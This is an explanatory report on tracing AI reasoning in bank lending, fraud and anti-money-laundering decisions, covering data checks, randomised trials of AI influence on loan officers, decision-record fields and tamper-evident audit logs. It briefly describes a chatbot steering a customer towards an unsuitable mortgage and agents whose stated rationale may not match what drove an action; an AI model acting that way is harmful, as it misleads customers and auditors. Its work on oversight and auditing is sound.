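# Tracing AI reasoning in bank decisions: how it is recorded, reviewed and challenged

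## How AI output enters a bank decision, and what data checks leave out

Banks use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, which card payments to block and which transfers to report as possible money laundering. Sometimes the AI's output settles the matter, and sometimes an employee sees it first and then decides. In both cases, a customer who did not get the loan, an auditor, a supervisor or a judge may later have to find out how the output was produced and what part it played in the decision. Traceability is the ability to show both.

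Banks have had far more practice at checking the data that go into a decision than at tracing AI reasoning. Good data checks can establish that every figure going in was right, but banks need separate evidence of what the system did with those figures and what the employee did with the system's output.

### Three forms of AI, and how common they are

A scoring model takes a fixed list of facts about an applicant, such as turnover, debts and missed payments, and uses the record of past loans to calculate the probability that the applicant will default. Lenders have used such models for decades. The newer ones are mostly built from decision trees, which sort applicants into smaller and smaller groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that a sample of European banks used decision trees for both credit scoring and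 fraud detection, and neural networks mainly for fraud detection.

Given a set of accounts and an instruction, a language model can draft a summary or a recommendation, usually with reasons.

An agent chooses and carries out steps itself. It might fetch a firm's accounts, query a credit bureau, ask the applicant for a missing document or start a payment. Much of the banking literature on agents is still about uses that banks might adopt. The Euro Banking Association (2026), an industry body, identified more than 40 possible uses in embedded finance (financial services offered inside another company's product) and shortlisted five, including a cashflow optimiser.

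*In data we trust?* (Crisanto, Currat and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, reports that around 92% of EU banks in a sample of 85 were using AI in September 2025, and that most of it was traditional AI. For newer systems, a factsheet from the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025), an EU regulator, reports that 55% of surveyed banks had general-purpose or agentic AI somewhere in their consumer-facing processes. According to the EBA's *Special topic* on AI, the most frequent uses are profiling clients for commercial purposes and providing customer support, while credit scoring is less common.

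Figures from the European Central Bank (ECB) come closer to actual decisions. For the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), supervisors met 13 banks between May and August 2025. Ten used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection. According to the ECB, these groups made up about 67% of the large banks it supervises that reported live use of AI for credit scoring, and about 26% of those that reported it for fraud detection. This implies that, of the roughly 110 large banks under ECB supervision, only about 15 reported live use of AI for credit scoring and 38 for fraud detection.

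None of the 13 banks used generative AI, which includes language models, for credit scoring. They cited development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness. For most loans, the AI output supported a human decision. The exception was small retail loans, which the ECB describes as "sometimes" automated on one slide and "often" automated on another. Banks also differed on what counts as human involvement. At some, a person only explained the credit decision to customers who asked.

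All of this evidence is more than a year old and rests on what the banks told the ECB about themselves, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so few banks. In March 2026, 85 banks answered a newer survey, the EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), on which AI techniques they use for each purpose, who developed the systems and where they host them. None of those three questions concerns what staff do with the output. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a joint project with the International Monetary Fund and others, describes policymakers as struggling to tell real value from technological promise. Supervisors' surveys contain no figure for how often AI output changes a bank's decision.

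### A loan application

In an invented case, a small joinery firm asks its bank for a five-year loan of 150,000 euros. Its latest accounts show an operating profit of 14,000 euros, down from 62,000 the year before. A note to the accounts explains that the firm spent 48,000 euros during the year on moving to a larger workshop. The application also includes a signed two-year contract to fit out a chain of clinics.

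The bank's scoring model estimates a 6% chance of default within a year. In that range, the bank's rules leave the decision to a person. A language model then reviews the accounts and the application and drafts a two-page memo recommending refusal. A loan officer receives the score and the memo and refuses the loan.

This bank has gone further than the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops, though perhaps not as far as it seems. An established kind of scoring model still produces the number, and the language model only writes the memo.

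### What data-quality control does

Crisanto and colleagues define data quality as the degree to which data meet the standards necessary for their intended purpose, and list accuracy, completeness, consistency, timeliness and relevance among its attributes. For banks, the main reference is the *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (BCBS 239), published in 2013 by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. The committee wrote the principles because many banks could not add up their own exposures quickly or correctly during the financial crisis. They were meant first for the largest banks and cover risk reports and risk models, so applying them to a single loan file stretches their scope somewhat, but the checks carry over well enough.

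Banks check accuracy largely through reconciliation, which the committee defines as comparing items and explaining the differences. In the joinery case, a person or program compares the 14,000 euros in the bank's system with the figure in the firm's accounts. To check completeness, the bank goes through a list of required documents, including the contract and the notes to the accounts, and confirms that each one is there. To check timeliness, it confirms that the accounts cover the latest financial year and that the credit bureau's report is from this week.

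Data lineage is the record of where an item came from and how it changed along the way. Here it would run from a line in the accounts, through the upload tool, to the scoring model's input field. The Basel Committee's newsletter *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) describes lineage as important for confirming data quality but still difficult for banks, because old systems and scattered data make a complete record expensive to build and maintain.

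Each of these checks compares the data with an outside source or rule. Because of this, two people who run the same check on the same file should get the same result, and software can do most of the checking.

Banks still have work to do on their data. The largest were supposed to meet BCBS 239 by January 2016, but Crisanto and colleagues report that only two of the 31 banks the Basel Committee assessed for its 2023 progress report complied fully with every principle. They also cite a survey by the Institute of International Finance and EY in which 79% of financial institutions named data quality as a key barrier to putting AI into production. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, four of the five biggest AI risks that British firms perceived concerned data. Only a few of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops said that they effectively applied their data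 standards in practice and adjusted them to AI models.

One recent idea is a label for the data behind an AI model, like the nutrition label on food. Crosman (2026), in *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?*, reported in September that such a scheme from the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, a US industry group, was starting to take off. The label describes data and their sources. It would help a bank that buys a model from outside and cannot see what went into it, but would not help anyone reconstruct the joinery firm's refusal.

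### Correct data, bad decision

Suppose the bank's data team goes through the joinery file afterwards and finds nothing wrong. The profit really was 14,000 euros, and every document was there and current. The refusal can still be a bad decision in at least three ways.

The language model may have misread the cost of the move. Repayments on the loan would come to roughly 35,000 euros a year. If the memo treats 14,000 euros as the firm's normal profit, the firm appears unable to afford the loan. But the move happened only once, and without it the profit would have been 62,000 euros, the same as the year before, which covers the repayments about 1.8 times. The 14,000 euro figure is correct, but it can support opposite recommendations depending on how the model interprets one note.

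Or the two-page memo that the officer receives may leave out the clinic contract. The contract was in the file, so the completeness check passed, and the language model received it.

In the third version, the memo is sound. The officer has a pile of files to clear, looks at the last line, sees a recommendation to refuse and signs. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking automation bias. The outcome is fine because the memo was sound, but the bank has not learned whether its human check works.

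A data manager could object that this view of data quality is too narrow, because data should also be fit for its purpose. By that standard, a profit figure that mixes ordinary costs with a one-off is poor data for a lending decision, and the bank should record exceptional items in a separate field. This would probably prevent the first error. It works because someone foresaw the problem and wrote a rule for it, but a language model that reads whole documents can misread any sentence in them, and no bank can create a field for every sentence. A separate field also wouldn't help with the missing contract, where the output was incomplete even though the input was complete.

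Crisanto and colleagues separate two meanings of accuracy. In data protection law, accuracy means that personal data are correct and complete. In AI, statistical accuracy means how often a system's predictions match known outcomes when tested. The first does not guarantee the second. Crisanto and colleagues note that generative AI will produce some false information even after training on high-quality, representative data. Statistical accuracy also does not settle an individual case. If the scoring model is well calibrated, about six in every hundred firms with the joinery's score will default. The bank can use that rate to set prices and reserves, but not to determine whether it was right about the joinery.

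Singh and colleagues write that poor data inputs will inevitably lead to unreliable results. This seems right, and it is a good reason to spend money on data. But it does not follow that good inputs lead to reliable results, and a bank that offers its data controls as evidence of sound AI decisions is assuming that they do.

In 2013 the Basel Committee warned in BCBS 239 that data alone do not guarantee that a board receives the right information to make decisions about risk. It allowed banks to leave information out of a report only if the decision-makers would not have judged differently had they known it. For the joinery memo, this is the right test to apply to the clinic contract. But BCBS 239 applies the test to gaps in risk data and risk reports. To apply it to AI output, a bank must be able to reconstruct what the output was, what the officer took from it and what would have happened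 otherwise.

### The four links of a trace

That reconstruction has four links, and a bank needs separate evidence for each.

| Link | What the bank must be able to show | In the joinery case |
|---|---|---|
| Input to output | Which inputs, and which version of the system, produced this output | The documents that the language model received, including the note on the move, and the memo that came back |
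| Output to stated reason | Whether the stated reason matches what drove the output | The memo cites falling profit; the firm's trade may have weighed more |
| Output to human judgement | Whether the person read the output, and what difference it made | The officer may have weighed the memo, skimmed it, or already decided to refuse |
| Judgement to decision | How the person's view became the bank's action | The refusal may reflect the officer's own view, a cap on lending to the building trade, or a manager's instruction |

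Data checks cover only the inputs at the start of the first row. A bank can also have one link in excellent order while another is missing. For example, it might store every document and memo for years without knowing whether its officers open the memos.

The chain differs with the form of AI. When a bank automates small retail loans, the third link disappears because a rule turns the score directly into an approval or a refusal, and the bank has to be able to explain the rule and say who set it. With an agent, the first link gets longer. A scoring model has a fixed list of inputs that a data team can check in advance, but an agent selects its inputs as it goes, and the result of one step becomes the input to the next. If an agent had assembled the joinery file without opening the folder that held the clinic contract, every document it retrieved could still have passed every data check.

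### Who is responsible for what

Banks divide the work of control among three groups, called lines of defence. The first is the business itself, which in the joinery case includes the loan officer and the head of small-business lending, who is the business owner of the memo tool. The second is an independent risk function, which tests and monitors what the business uses. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two have done their work. For that reason, the Basel Committee wants the second line's validation of risk data to stay separate from audit. Crisanto and colleagues find that US model-risk guidance from 2011 divides duties similarly among model owners, control groups and internal audit.

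BCBS 239 sets fairly concrete duties for data. It makes the business owner responsible for ensuring that front-office staff enter data correctly, keep them current and follow the bank's definitions. A bank has to work out the equivalent duties for the rest of the chain itself. The head of lending could answer for whether officers read the memos, the risk function could test whether the language model handles one-off costs properly, and internal audit could check that the tests took place and that someone fixed any problems they revealed. Most of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops were fitting AI into their existing risk management in roughly this way, and the ECB notes that the effectiveness of these arrangements is "yet to be measured". Singh and colleagues say that oversight by the second and third lines in particular may need further development.

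## Finding out whether an AI output changed a decision

The memo's influence is the difference between what the loan officer decided after reading it and what the officer would have decided without it. Nobody can look up the second decision, because the officer decided only once, with the memo already read. By contrast, a data manager who doubts the 14,000 euros in the joinery file can check the figure against the firm's accounts.

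The bank's logs don't show whether the memo changed the officer's decision. They can show that the officer opened the memo, kept it open for four minutes and then refused the loan, as the memo recommended. But the log would be the same if the officer had already decided to refuse because of the drop in profit and opened the memo only because the procedure requires it.

The effect of an AI output is easier to test when the decision is fully automated. A bank can put the same application through the same lending rule twice, once with the model's score and once with the average score in its place, and see whether the result changes. An officer who has read an AI memo can't decide the same case again as if they hadn't read it.

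### Withholding the recommendation

For a group of files, though, a bank can estimate the missing decisions. Average influence is

P(refuse | recommendation shown) − P(refuse | recommendation withheld)

or, in words, the refusal rate when officers see the recommendation minus the refusal rate when they don't.

Suppose that a language model recommends refusal on 1,000 files (the numbers are invented). The bank randomly selects 500 to give to officers with the recommendation and gives them the other 500 without it. Officers refuse 300 of the files with the recommendation (60%) and 200 of those without it (40%), so the recommendation's average influence is 20 percentage points. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about six points either way.

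The comparison is reliable only if the memo is assigned by lot. If officers could choose when to open it, they would probably do so for the difficult files, and they would refuse more of those anyway. The refusal rate with the memo would be higher even if the memo had never changed anyone's mind. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways the bank never recorded.

The system also has to process the 500 files on which officers see no recommendation. Otherwise the bank would not know which of them the AI would have recommended refusing and would have nothing to compare. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) calls this silent deployment, in which the tool runs and the bank stores its recommendation, but the person deciding doesn't see it.

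A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial of this kind. Clerks calculated a risk assessment for every arrested person, with a recommendation on bail, but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyses the first 1,891 cases. By its counts, the judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the printout and 25.6% with it, so the average influence was close to zero. With the printout, the share of women who had to pay fell from 21% to 16%, while the share of men rose from 26% to 28%. Imai and colleagues treat these differences between groups as suggestive only, but an average near zero can hide shifts in opposite directions, and a lender would want to check for them.

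The same method has worked inside a bank. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a four-month trial in eight branches of BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to small firms. A research assistant sat with the credit committee and drew a random number for each application to determine how the committee would use its credit score. The committee decided 335 applications without the score and 563 with it. For the other 523, it recorded a provisional decision before seeing the score.

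These committees rejected almost nobody, because loan officers had already screened the applicants in the field. But they sometimes made no decision and instead passed the file to a regional manager or sent the officer back for more information. This happened 11% of the time without a score, and the score reduced that by 4.6 percentage points. Paravisini and Schoar found no effect on whether the bank eventually issued the loan. The score mostly changed who decided, so a bank that counted only approvals and refusals would have missed its effect.

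In the trial's first month, committees with a score reached a decision about 8 percentage points more often than committees without one. By the third month the difference had disappeared, apparently because committee members had learned to guess the score from the file. The files with withheld scores therefore no longer showed how a bank would decide without the tool, and any bank copying the trial should expect the same problem.

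Wang and Baiocchi show that assigning a tool at random file by file gives biased results whenever people adapt to it, whether by trusting it too much, tiring of its alerts or learning when it is right. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with repeated exposure. They propose randomising the people who decide instead, so that some always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it on staggered dates. A bank could then separate the memo's effect on an officer's first day with it from the effect of getting used to it. It could also compare the performance of officers who lose the memo after relying on it with that of colleagues who never had it.

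This reduces precision, since a bank has far fewer officers than files. Wang and Baiocchi developed the design for a fixed algorithm that recommends a single action. They think the same ideas apply to language models, but the results would be harder to interpret if the supplier updated the model during the trial.

When a bank launches an AI tool, it can draw lots to decide which officers receive the recommendations first. A head of lending might object that withholding a good recommendation means knowingly making some worse decisions. This is a fair objection to a permanent trial, but it is much weaker at launch, because the bank has no evidence yet that the recommendation is good and probably can't train every officer at once anyway.

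### One refused applicant

The owner of the joinery firm wants to know about one refusal, but the 20 points are an average over many cases. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) calls the quantity the owner needs the probability of necessity. It is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both happened. Here it is the chance that the officer would have approved the loan without the recommendation, given that the officer saw it and refused.

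Even a perfect trial usually can't pin this number down, but it sets limits. Call the refusal rate with the recommendation S and the rate without it W. Tian and Pearl show that, after random assignment, the probability of necessity lies between

max(0, S − W) / S  and  min(S, 1 − W) / S

With S at 0.6 and W at 0.4, the lower limit is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third, and the upper limit is 0.6 / 0.6, or 1. Leaving aside sampling error, the recommendation was necessary for at least 100 of the 300 refusals, and possibly for all of them.

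Counting files helps show where these limits come from. Each of the 500 files that officers saw with the recommendation belongs in one row of this table, depending on what the officer would decide with it and without it.

| What the officer would do | Files, if the recommendation never backfires | Files, at the other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse with or without the recommendation | 200 | 0 |
| Refuse only with it | 100 | 300 |
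| Refuse only without it | 0 | 200 |
| Approve with or without it | 200 | 0 |

The trial recorded 300 refusals with the recommendation and 200 in the matching group. The top two rows must therefore add up to 300, and the rows "with or without" and "only without it" must add up to 200. Both columns meet these conditions, so the trial's results can't distinguish between them.

The right-hand column is hard to believe because every decision in it depends on the recommendation, and in 200 cases a recommendation to refuse leads the officer to approve. A bank could assume that such cases never occur, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. Under that assumption, only the left-hand column is possible, and the probability of necessity is exactly one third.

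But a few recommendations could quite plausibly backfire. An officer working without the memo might refuse the joinery on its latest profit alone, but with the memo might look up the note on the move and approve. Banks may even encourage officers to question AI recommendations. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports that a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University found that loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when encouraged to do so. If the recommendation backfired in 20 of the 500 files, it would have been necessary for 120 of the 300 refusals, or 40%.

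These limits could matter in a dispute. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a doubling of risk as the test for legal responsibility, because the cause was then more likely than not necessary for the harm. In the invented trial, the recommendation multiplies the refusal rate by only 1.5, so the joinery's owner could not pass that test. But the bank could not prove that the recommendation was probably unnecessary for the refusal without assuming monotonicity.

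*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that more detail about the files can narrow the range. Suppose half the firms in each group of the trial had missed a loan payment in the past year. Officers refused 240 of 250 such firms with the recommendation and 190 of 250 without it. Among firms with a clean record, they refused 60 of 250 with it and 10 of 250 without it. The totals are still 300 refusals with the recommendation and 200 without it. The probability of necessity is now between 21% and 25% for a refused firm with a missed payment, and between 83% and 100% for a refused firm with a clean record. Over all 300 refusals, the range shrinks from 33–100% to 33–40%. If the joinery has a clean record, the recommendation very probably decided its case. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends this work to cases where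 an analyst knows only part of how the causes are related.

If officers normally choose whether to open the memo, the bank needs figures from ordinary use as well as from the trial. Tian and Pearl show why with a made-up legal case about a drug, using numbers chosen to make the point. In an experiment, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which suggests that the drug was necessary for only an eighth of the deaths among those who took it. But when patients choose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users die and 28 in 1,000 non-users. Combining the two sets of figures shows that every user who died would have lived without the drug, because the patients who were going to die anyway had all avoided it. The same point applies to lending, because files on which officers choose to read the memo may differ from files on which a trial puts it in front of them.

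### Cheaper measures

Many banks will not want to withhold the AI's recommendation from officers. They could instead have officers record a provisional judgement before seeing the recommendation, then compare that judgement with the final decision. The provisional judgement appears to show what the officer would have decided on each file without the AI. Recording it also takes little time. At BancaMia, committees that recorded a provisional decision took about 17 seconds longer per application than those that saw the score straight away, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

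However, the tool already influences the provisional judgement. BancaMia's committees knew that the score would appear as soon as they had recorded a view. Compared with committees that got no score, they reached a provisional decision 3.9 percentage points more often and a final decision 5.2 points more often. About three quarters of the effect therefore came before anyone saw the score. Paravisini and Schoar attribute this to incentives, since committees worked harder when they knew that a score would appear beside their judgement. A bank that counted only changes of mind would have found about a quarter of the score's effect. Officers may also stick to a view because they have written it down, which would lower the estimate further.

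Override rates are even easier to collect, since most systems already store the recommendation and the decision, but they don't measure the model's influence. In the invented trial, officers who see a recommendation to refuse follow it 60% of the time and override it 40% of the time. Officers who never saw the recommendation still refused 40% of the files, so much of what looks like compliance is agreement. At another bank, officers and the model might agree on 95 files out of 100 because both are good at the job, and the model might have no influence. A high override rate doesn't prove independence either, since seeing the recommendation in the trial raised refusals by 20 percentage points even though officers often overrode it.

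Override rates also depend on how easy overriding is. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 firms that sell to customers on credit and get a risk score and a suggested credit limit for each customer from an outside platform. A random half received a slider for adjusting the suggestion, and their departures from the suggested limit grew by 18% more than the other firms' did. Adding a similar slider could raise a bank's override rate even if the quality of its model stayed the same.

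*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an AI influencing decisions even though people often didn't follow it. In the experiment, 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They were randomly assigned no AI, an AI that ignored gender and nationality, or one that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But participants without AI tended to favour women, while those with the second AI tended to favour men. This comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence of influence than the 55% figure, though the size of the shift may not carry over to a bank, because the stakes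 were a few euros and the applicants were volunteers in a game.

A single override rate also averages over very different loans. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied an online small-business lender where officers decide after an AI recommendation. They find that officers add more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when a decision uses more soft information, which is what an officer learns about a borrower but can't easily enter in a form. A bank should probably report override rates separately for loans that rely more on soft information.

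The remaining method is to compare refusals before and after launch. If refusals rise from 40% to 60% in the quarter after the memo arrives, the cause may be the memo, higher interest rates or weaker firms applying. Paravisini and Schoar point out that lenders tend to adopt scoring in response to changes in their environment, and to change job descriptions or pay at the same time. They therefore compared the eight pilot branches with eight similar branches over the same weeks. The number of loans did not change. The share that defaulted fell by about 1.2 percentage points, but the evidence for that fall is weak. This kind of comparison rules out anything that affects all branches equally, and it avoids the problem of committees learning to guess the score. It fails if something else happened only in the pilot branches.

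Any of these figures can go out of date. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), about college advisers who use an algorithm, notes that people may rely on a tool more or less if its rate of false alarms changes. It recommends that trials keep both the algorithm's outputs and descriptions of how staff used them. Without these records, a bank that finds a different average next year won't know why it changed.

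### Documents, queues and chains of systems

In all of these trials, the AI gave a score, grade or recommendation that could be hidden. AI can also affect a decision without recommending anything, by selecting or summarising the documents an officer reads, or by setting the order of cases. None of the trials measured that kind of influence.

If the AI summary leaves out the joinery's clinic contract, an officer who reads only the summary can't object to the omission, so the override rate stays at zero and the logs show no problem. To measure the effect, the bank could give some officers the summary as it stands and others the same summary with the contract added, again by lot, and compare their decisions. Testing the summary as a whole is harder, because the bank has to decide what officers would use instead. They might read all 80 pages, skim them for ten minutes or read a colleague's summary,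 and each would give a different answer. The sensible baseline is whatever the bank would do if it switched the tool off.

The effect of an AI output also depends on its design. In an online experiment, people performed better with recommendations designed to add to what they knew than with recommendations designed to automate the decision (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*). A summary that ends in a verdict could affect an officer's decision quite differently from one that points out what the officer might have missed, even if both draw on the same documents.

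An AI system that orders a queue influences what happens to the cases nobody looks at. Suppose a money-laundering team receives 100 alerts a day, has time for 60 and works through them in the order the system sets. The records contain 60 human decisions and nothing about the other 40 alerts. The bank could have investigators examine a few of those 40, chosen at random. If they would report 4% of them, the bank misses about 1.6 reports a day because of the cut-off.

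When a bank uses a chain of AI systems, testing each one alone can hide their combined effect. In the joinery case, the officer received both a score and a memo. Suppose that, on files where both point towards refusal, officers refuse 40% when they see neither, 58% when they see only one and 60% when they see both. Withholding either one lowers the refusal rate by two percentage points, but withholding both lowers it by 20. A bank that tested one system at a time would report that neither matters much. It would also need about 9,500 files in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, which is more than many small-business lenders could set aside.

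To measure the full effect, the bank has to assign cases at random to all four combinations. It also has to check whether the language model reads the score when it writes the memo. If it does, the score can still affect the decision through the memo even when the bank hides it from the officer, so the bank needs a second memo that the model wrote without the score.

The applicant's question gets harder in the same way. With these figures, the lower limit on the probability of necessity is about 3% each for the memo and the score, but one third for the two together. Tian and Pearl accept that their measure is too crude for causes that work through several stages, and say a proper definition must include the steps between cause and effect.

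## What the record of an AI-assisted decision has to hold

A bank can explain a refusal, or estimate how much an AI output influenced it, only from the material it kept. If the joinery's owner asks a year later why the bank refused the loan, the answer depends on the decision record, which is the evidence the bank stored about the language model's inputs and memo and the loan officer's actions.

### The fields, in the order the bank creates them

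The table shows a completed record for the joinery firm, based on the version of the case in which the language model misread the cost of the move. The details are fictional.

| Field | In the joinery record | Question in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and authority | The head of small-business lending approved the memo tool, as advice only, for loans up to 250,000 euros | Did the bank's own rules allow it to use the tool on this loan? |
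| Input snapshot | Copies of the accounts, application and clinic contract as they stood that day | Did the model receive the contract? |
| Model version and settings | The versions of the scoring model and the language model, and the settings sent to each | Which system produced the memo? |
| Instructions | The full text, including a request for a "cautious" assessment | Did the bank steer the model towards refusal? |
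| Retrieved passages | Three passages from the lending policy, one of them on one-off costs | Did the model have the right rule? |
| Tool calls | A repayment calculator received a profit of 14,000 euros and yearly repayments of 35,000, and returned 0.4 | Which profit figure did the model use? |
| Raw output | The two-page memo exactly as the model wrote it | What did the model recommend, and why, in its own words? |
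| Automatic checks | Pass: every figure in the memo appears in the accounts | What did the bank check before the officer saw the memo? |
| What the officer saw | The score, and the memo for four minutes; the officer did not open the accounts | Could the officer have noticed the mistake? |
| Edits and overrides | None | Did anyone disagree with the memo or change it? |
| Final decision | Refusal, for insufficient repayment capacity | What did the bank decide, and on what ground? |
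| Person responsible | The loan officer, who may refuse loans of this size alone | Who has to answer for the decision? |

The mistake is visible in the tool call. The model gave the calculator the 14,000 euros in the accounts instead of the 62,000 the firm would have earned without the move, so profit appeared to cover only two fifths of the repayments. A log of tool names alone would not have shown the mistake. The automatic check passed because 14,000 matched the figure in the accounts.

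The input snapshot should contain copies of the documents, because a link to the credit bureau's file will open the latest version, which may have changed since the decision. The record of the settings should contain the values the bank's software actually sent. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs of AI agents on made-up compliance alerts and data errors. The logs for two Claude models recorded a temperature of zero (temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words), but the software had sent no temperature, so the models had run on their supplier's default.

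The record should keep the model's raw output separate from whatever the bank's software extracts from it. In Khatchadourian's tests, when the software couldn't find a permitted answer in an agent's text, it filled in a default, which for compliance alerts was "investigate". The logs don't distinguish these defaults from answers the agent gave. A bank with logs like that could end up defending a default as if the model had recommended it.

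If the bank runs a trial of the memo's influence, the field for what the officer saw also has to include whether the bank withheld the recommendation and whether that choice was random. If the bank asks the officer for a provisional judgement, it should be recorded with the edits and overrides.

### Putting it all in one place

Much of this material may already exist. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to find out which version of the chatbot was live, what instructions it had and who had approved it. According to the paper, many organisations have these facts scattered across engineers' tracking tools, configuration files and email threads.

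Their audit trail has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs attached to the bank's existing software send an event whenever something happens, such as a test, a launch or a change of instructions. The storage layer adds each event to the end of a single log. The third layer gives auditors tools to search the log and check that it is intact. Every event has the same core fields, including a time, an actor, an event type and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the place where the model is used. An auditor can therefore find every event logged for the mortgage chatbot in the week of the complaint.

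Human approvals go into the same log, with the person's name, reasons and conditions. Software can then easily check some rules, such as that nobody launches a model without prior approval. Ojewale and colleagues accept that a trail can establish the order of events but not that one event caused another, so their bank would still have to interview staff to learn why the advice was bad. They built a small software library to show that the design is feasible, but have not tested whether it helps real investigators. They also say that a trail should link AI outputs to the decisions that follow, but they define no event type for this, so a bank would have to design its own fields to record the officer's screen, edits and decision.

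Industry requirements are shorter. *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, a draft control from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, requires firms to record every agent action, including the tools, inputs and rationale, and to keep these traces in reviewable form. It sets no retention period. The rationale would usually be the agent's own account, which may not be what drove the action. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Minimal Explanation Packet" for each outcome, containing the agent's tool calls, a summary of its plan, and hashes (digital fingerprints) of the evidence. The paper is a survey and doesn't test the packet.

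The record of an AI-assisted decision has to contain the right files and show how they fit together. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 records from AI agents that develop trading strategies. A language model acted as auditor and searched for specific pieces of evidence, with the same number of lookups each time. When the files were ordered by workflow stage and linked to each other, it found all the evidence, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. It found 43% of the evidence when the same files had no order or links, and 28% when it had only the final files. No decision could be replayed in either case. A human auditor with more time would probably do better with the unsorted files, but a bank that stores its memos in one system and its officers' decisions in another, with no shared case number, has much the same problem.

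### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) names five conditions an auditor needs to reach a defensible verdict on something an agent did, and argues that an audit fails if any is missing.

| Condition | Auditor's question | How a loan record could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log names the calculator but omits the figures it received |
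| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier draft that an automatic check rejected |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | The log has no time for the manager's approval, so it may have come after the refusal |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the memo tool but not the person who changed its instructions |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Anyone with access to the database can edit an entry unnoticed |

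Checking a rule under this scheme has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or nobody can tell. Nian and colleagues show that if a rule depends on a field the log never contains, nobody can tell whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds. A bank should therefore list the rules it wants to check before it decides what to log.

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of measurements. One is a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. The researchers treat these weaknesses as a sign that the projects would also fail an audit, since a system that doesn't check what goes into its tools is unlikely to keep trustworthy records of them. That seems plausible, but the scan didn't measure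 whether the projects' logs were complete, and none of the six is a banking system.

A program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against the rules and writes a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is not a good reason to avoid logging. The program also wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent acted, but only part of the chain of people and systems that had assigned the task.

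In the third set of experiments, several agents wrote a text together and the logs then went missing. Each agent's choice of words carried a faint statistical pattern that an auditor with the right key could detect. With four to six agents, this method assigned between 82% and 87% of the tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test, which stripped out every agent's identity, it scored only 22% to 24% for naming the agents, though other methods scored 4% at best. The method is a poor substitute for keeping the logs because it can't recover the calculator's inputs or show whether anyone broke a rule. The bank also has to build the pattern in beforehand, which for a rented model would probably need the supplier's help.

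All three sets of measurements come from tools the researchers built themselves, and they have not yet fully audited a working system.

### Showing that nobody changed the record

A bank in a dispute has an interest in what its own record contains, so outsiders need a way to check that nobody has edited it. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. There is no known practical way to find a second text that gives the same string. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before:

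h_i = H(h_(i−1) || record_i)

Here || means joining two pieces of text end to end.

Suppose the joinery table is a chain of 12 entries, with the calculator's inputs in entry 6. If someone later changes one of those inputs from 14,000 to 62,000, the hash of entry 6 no longer matches its contents. Correcting that hash creates a mismatch at entry 7, and so on to the end of the chain. An auditor who recalculates the hashes will know to start looking at the first mismatch.

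But someone who can write to the whole file can recalculate every hash from entry 6 onwards, and the chain will look intact again. The only sign of the change is that the final hash is different. The bank therefore has to lodge its latest hash where its own staff can't change it, such as with an external auditor or a time-stamping service. It should do this often, because a lodged hash doesn't protect entries written afterwards. Ojewale and colleagues suggest this, but the checker in their sample library only recalculates the chain, so it would miss a complete rewrite. Nian and colleagues rank digitally signed records above a plain chain. Signatures help as long as the person making the change doesn't hold the signing key.

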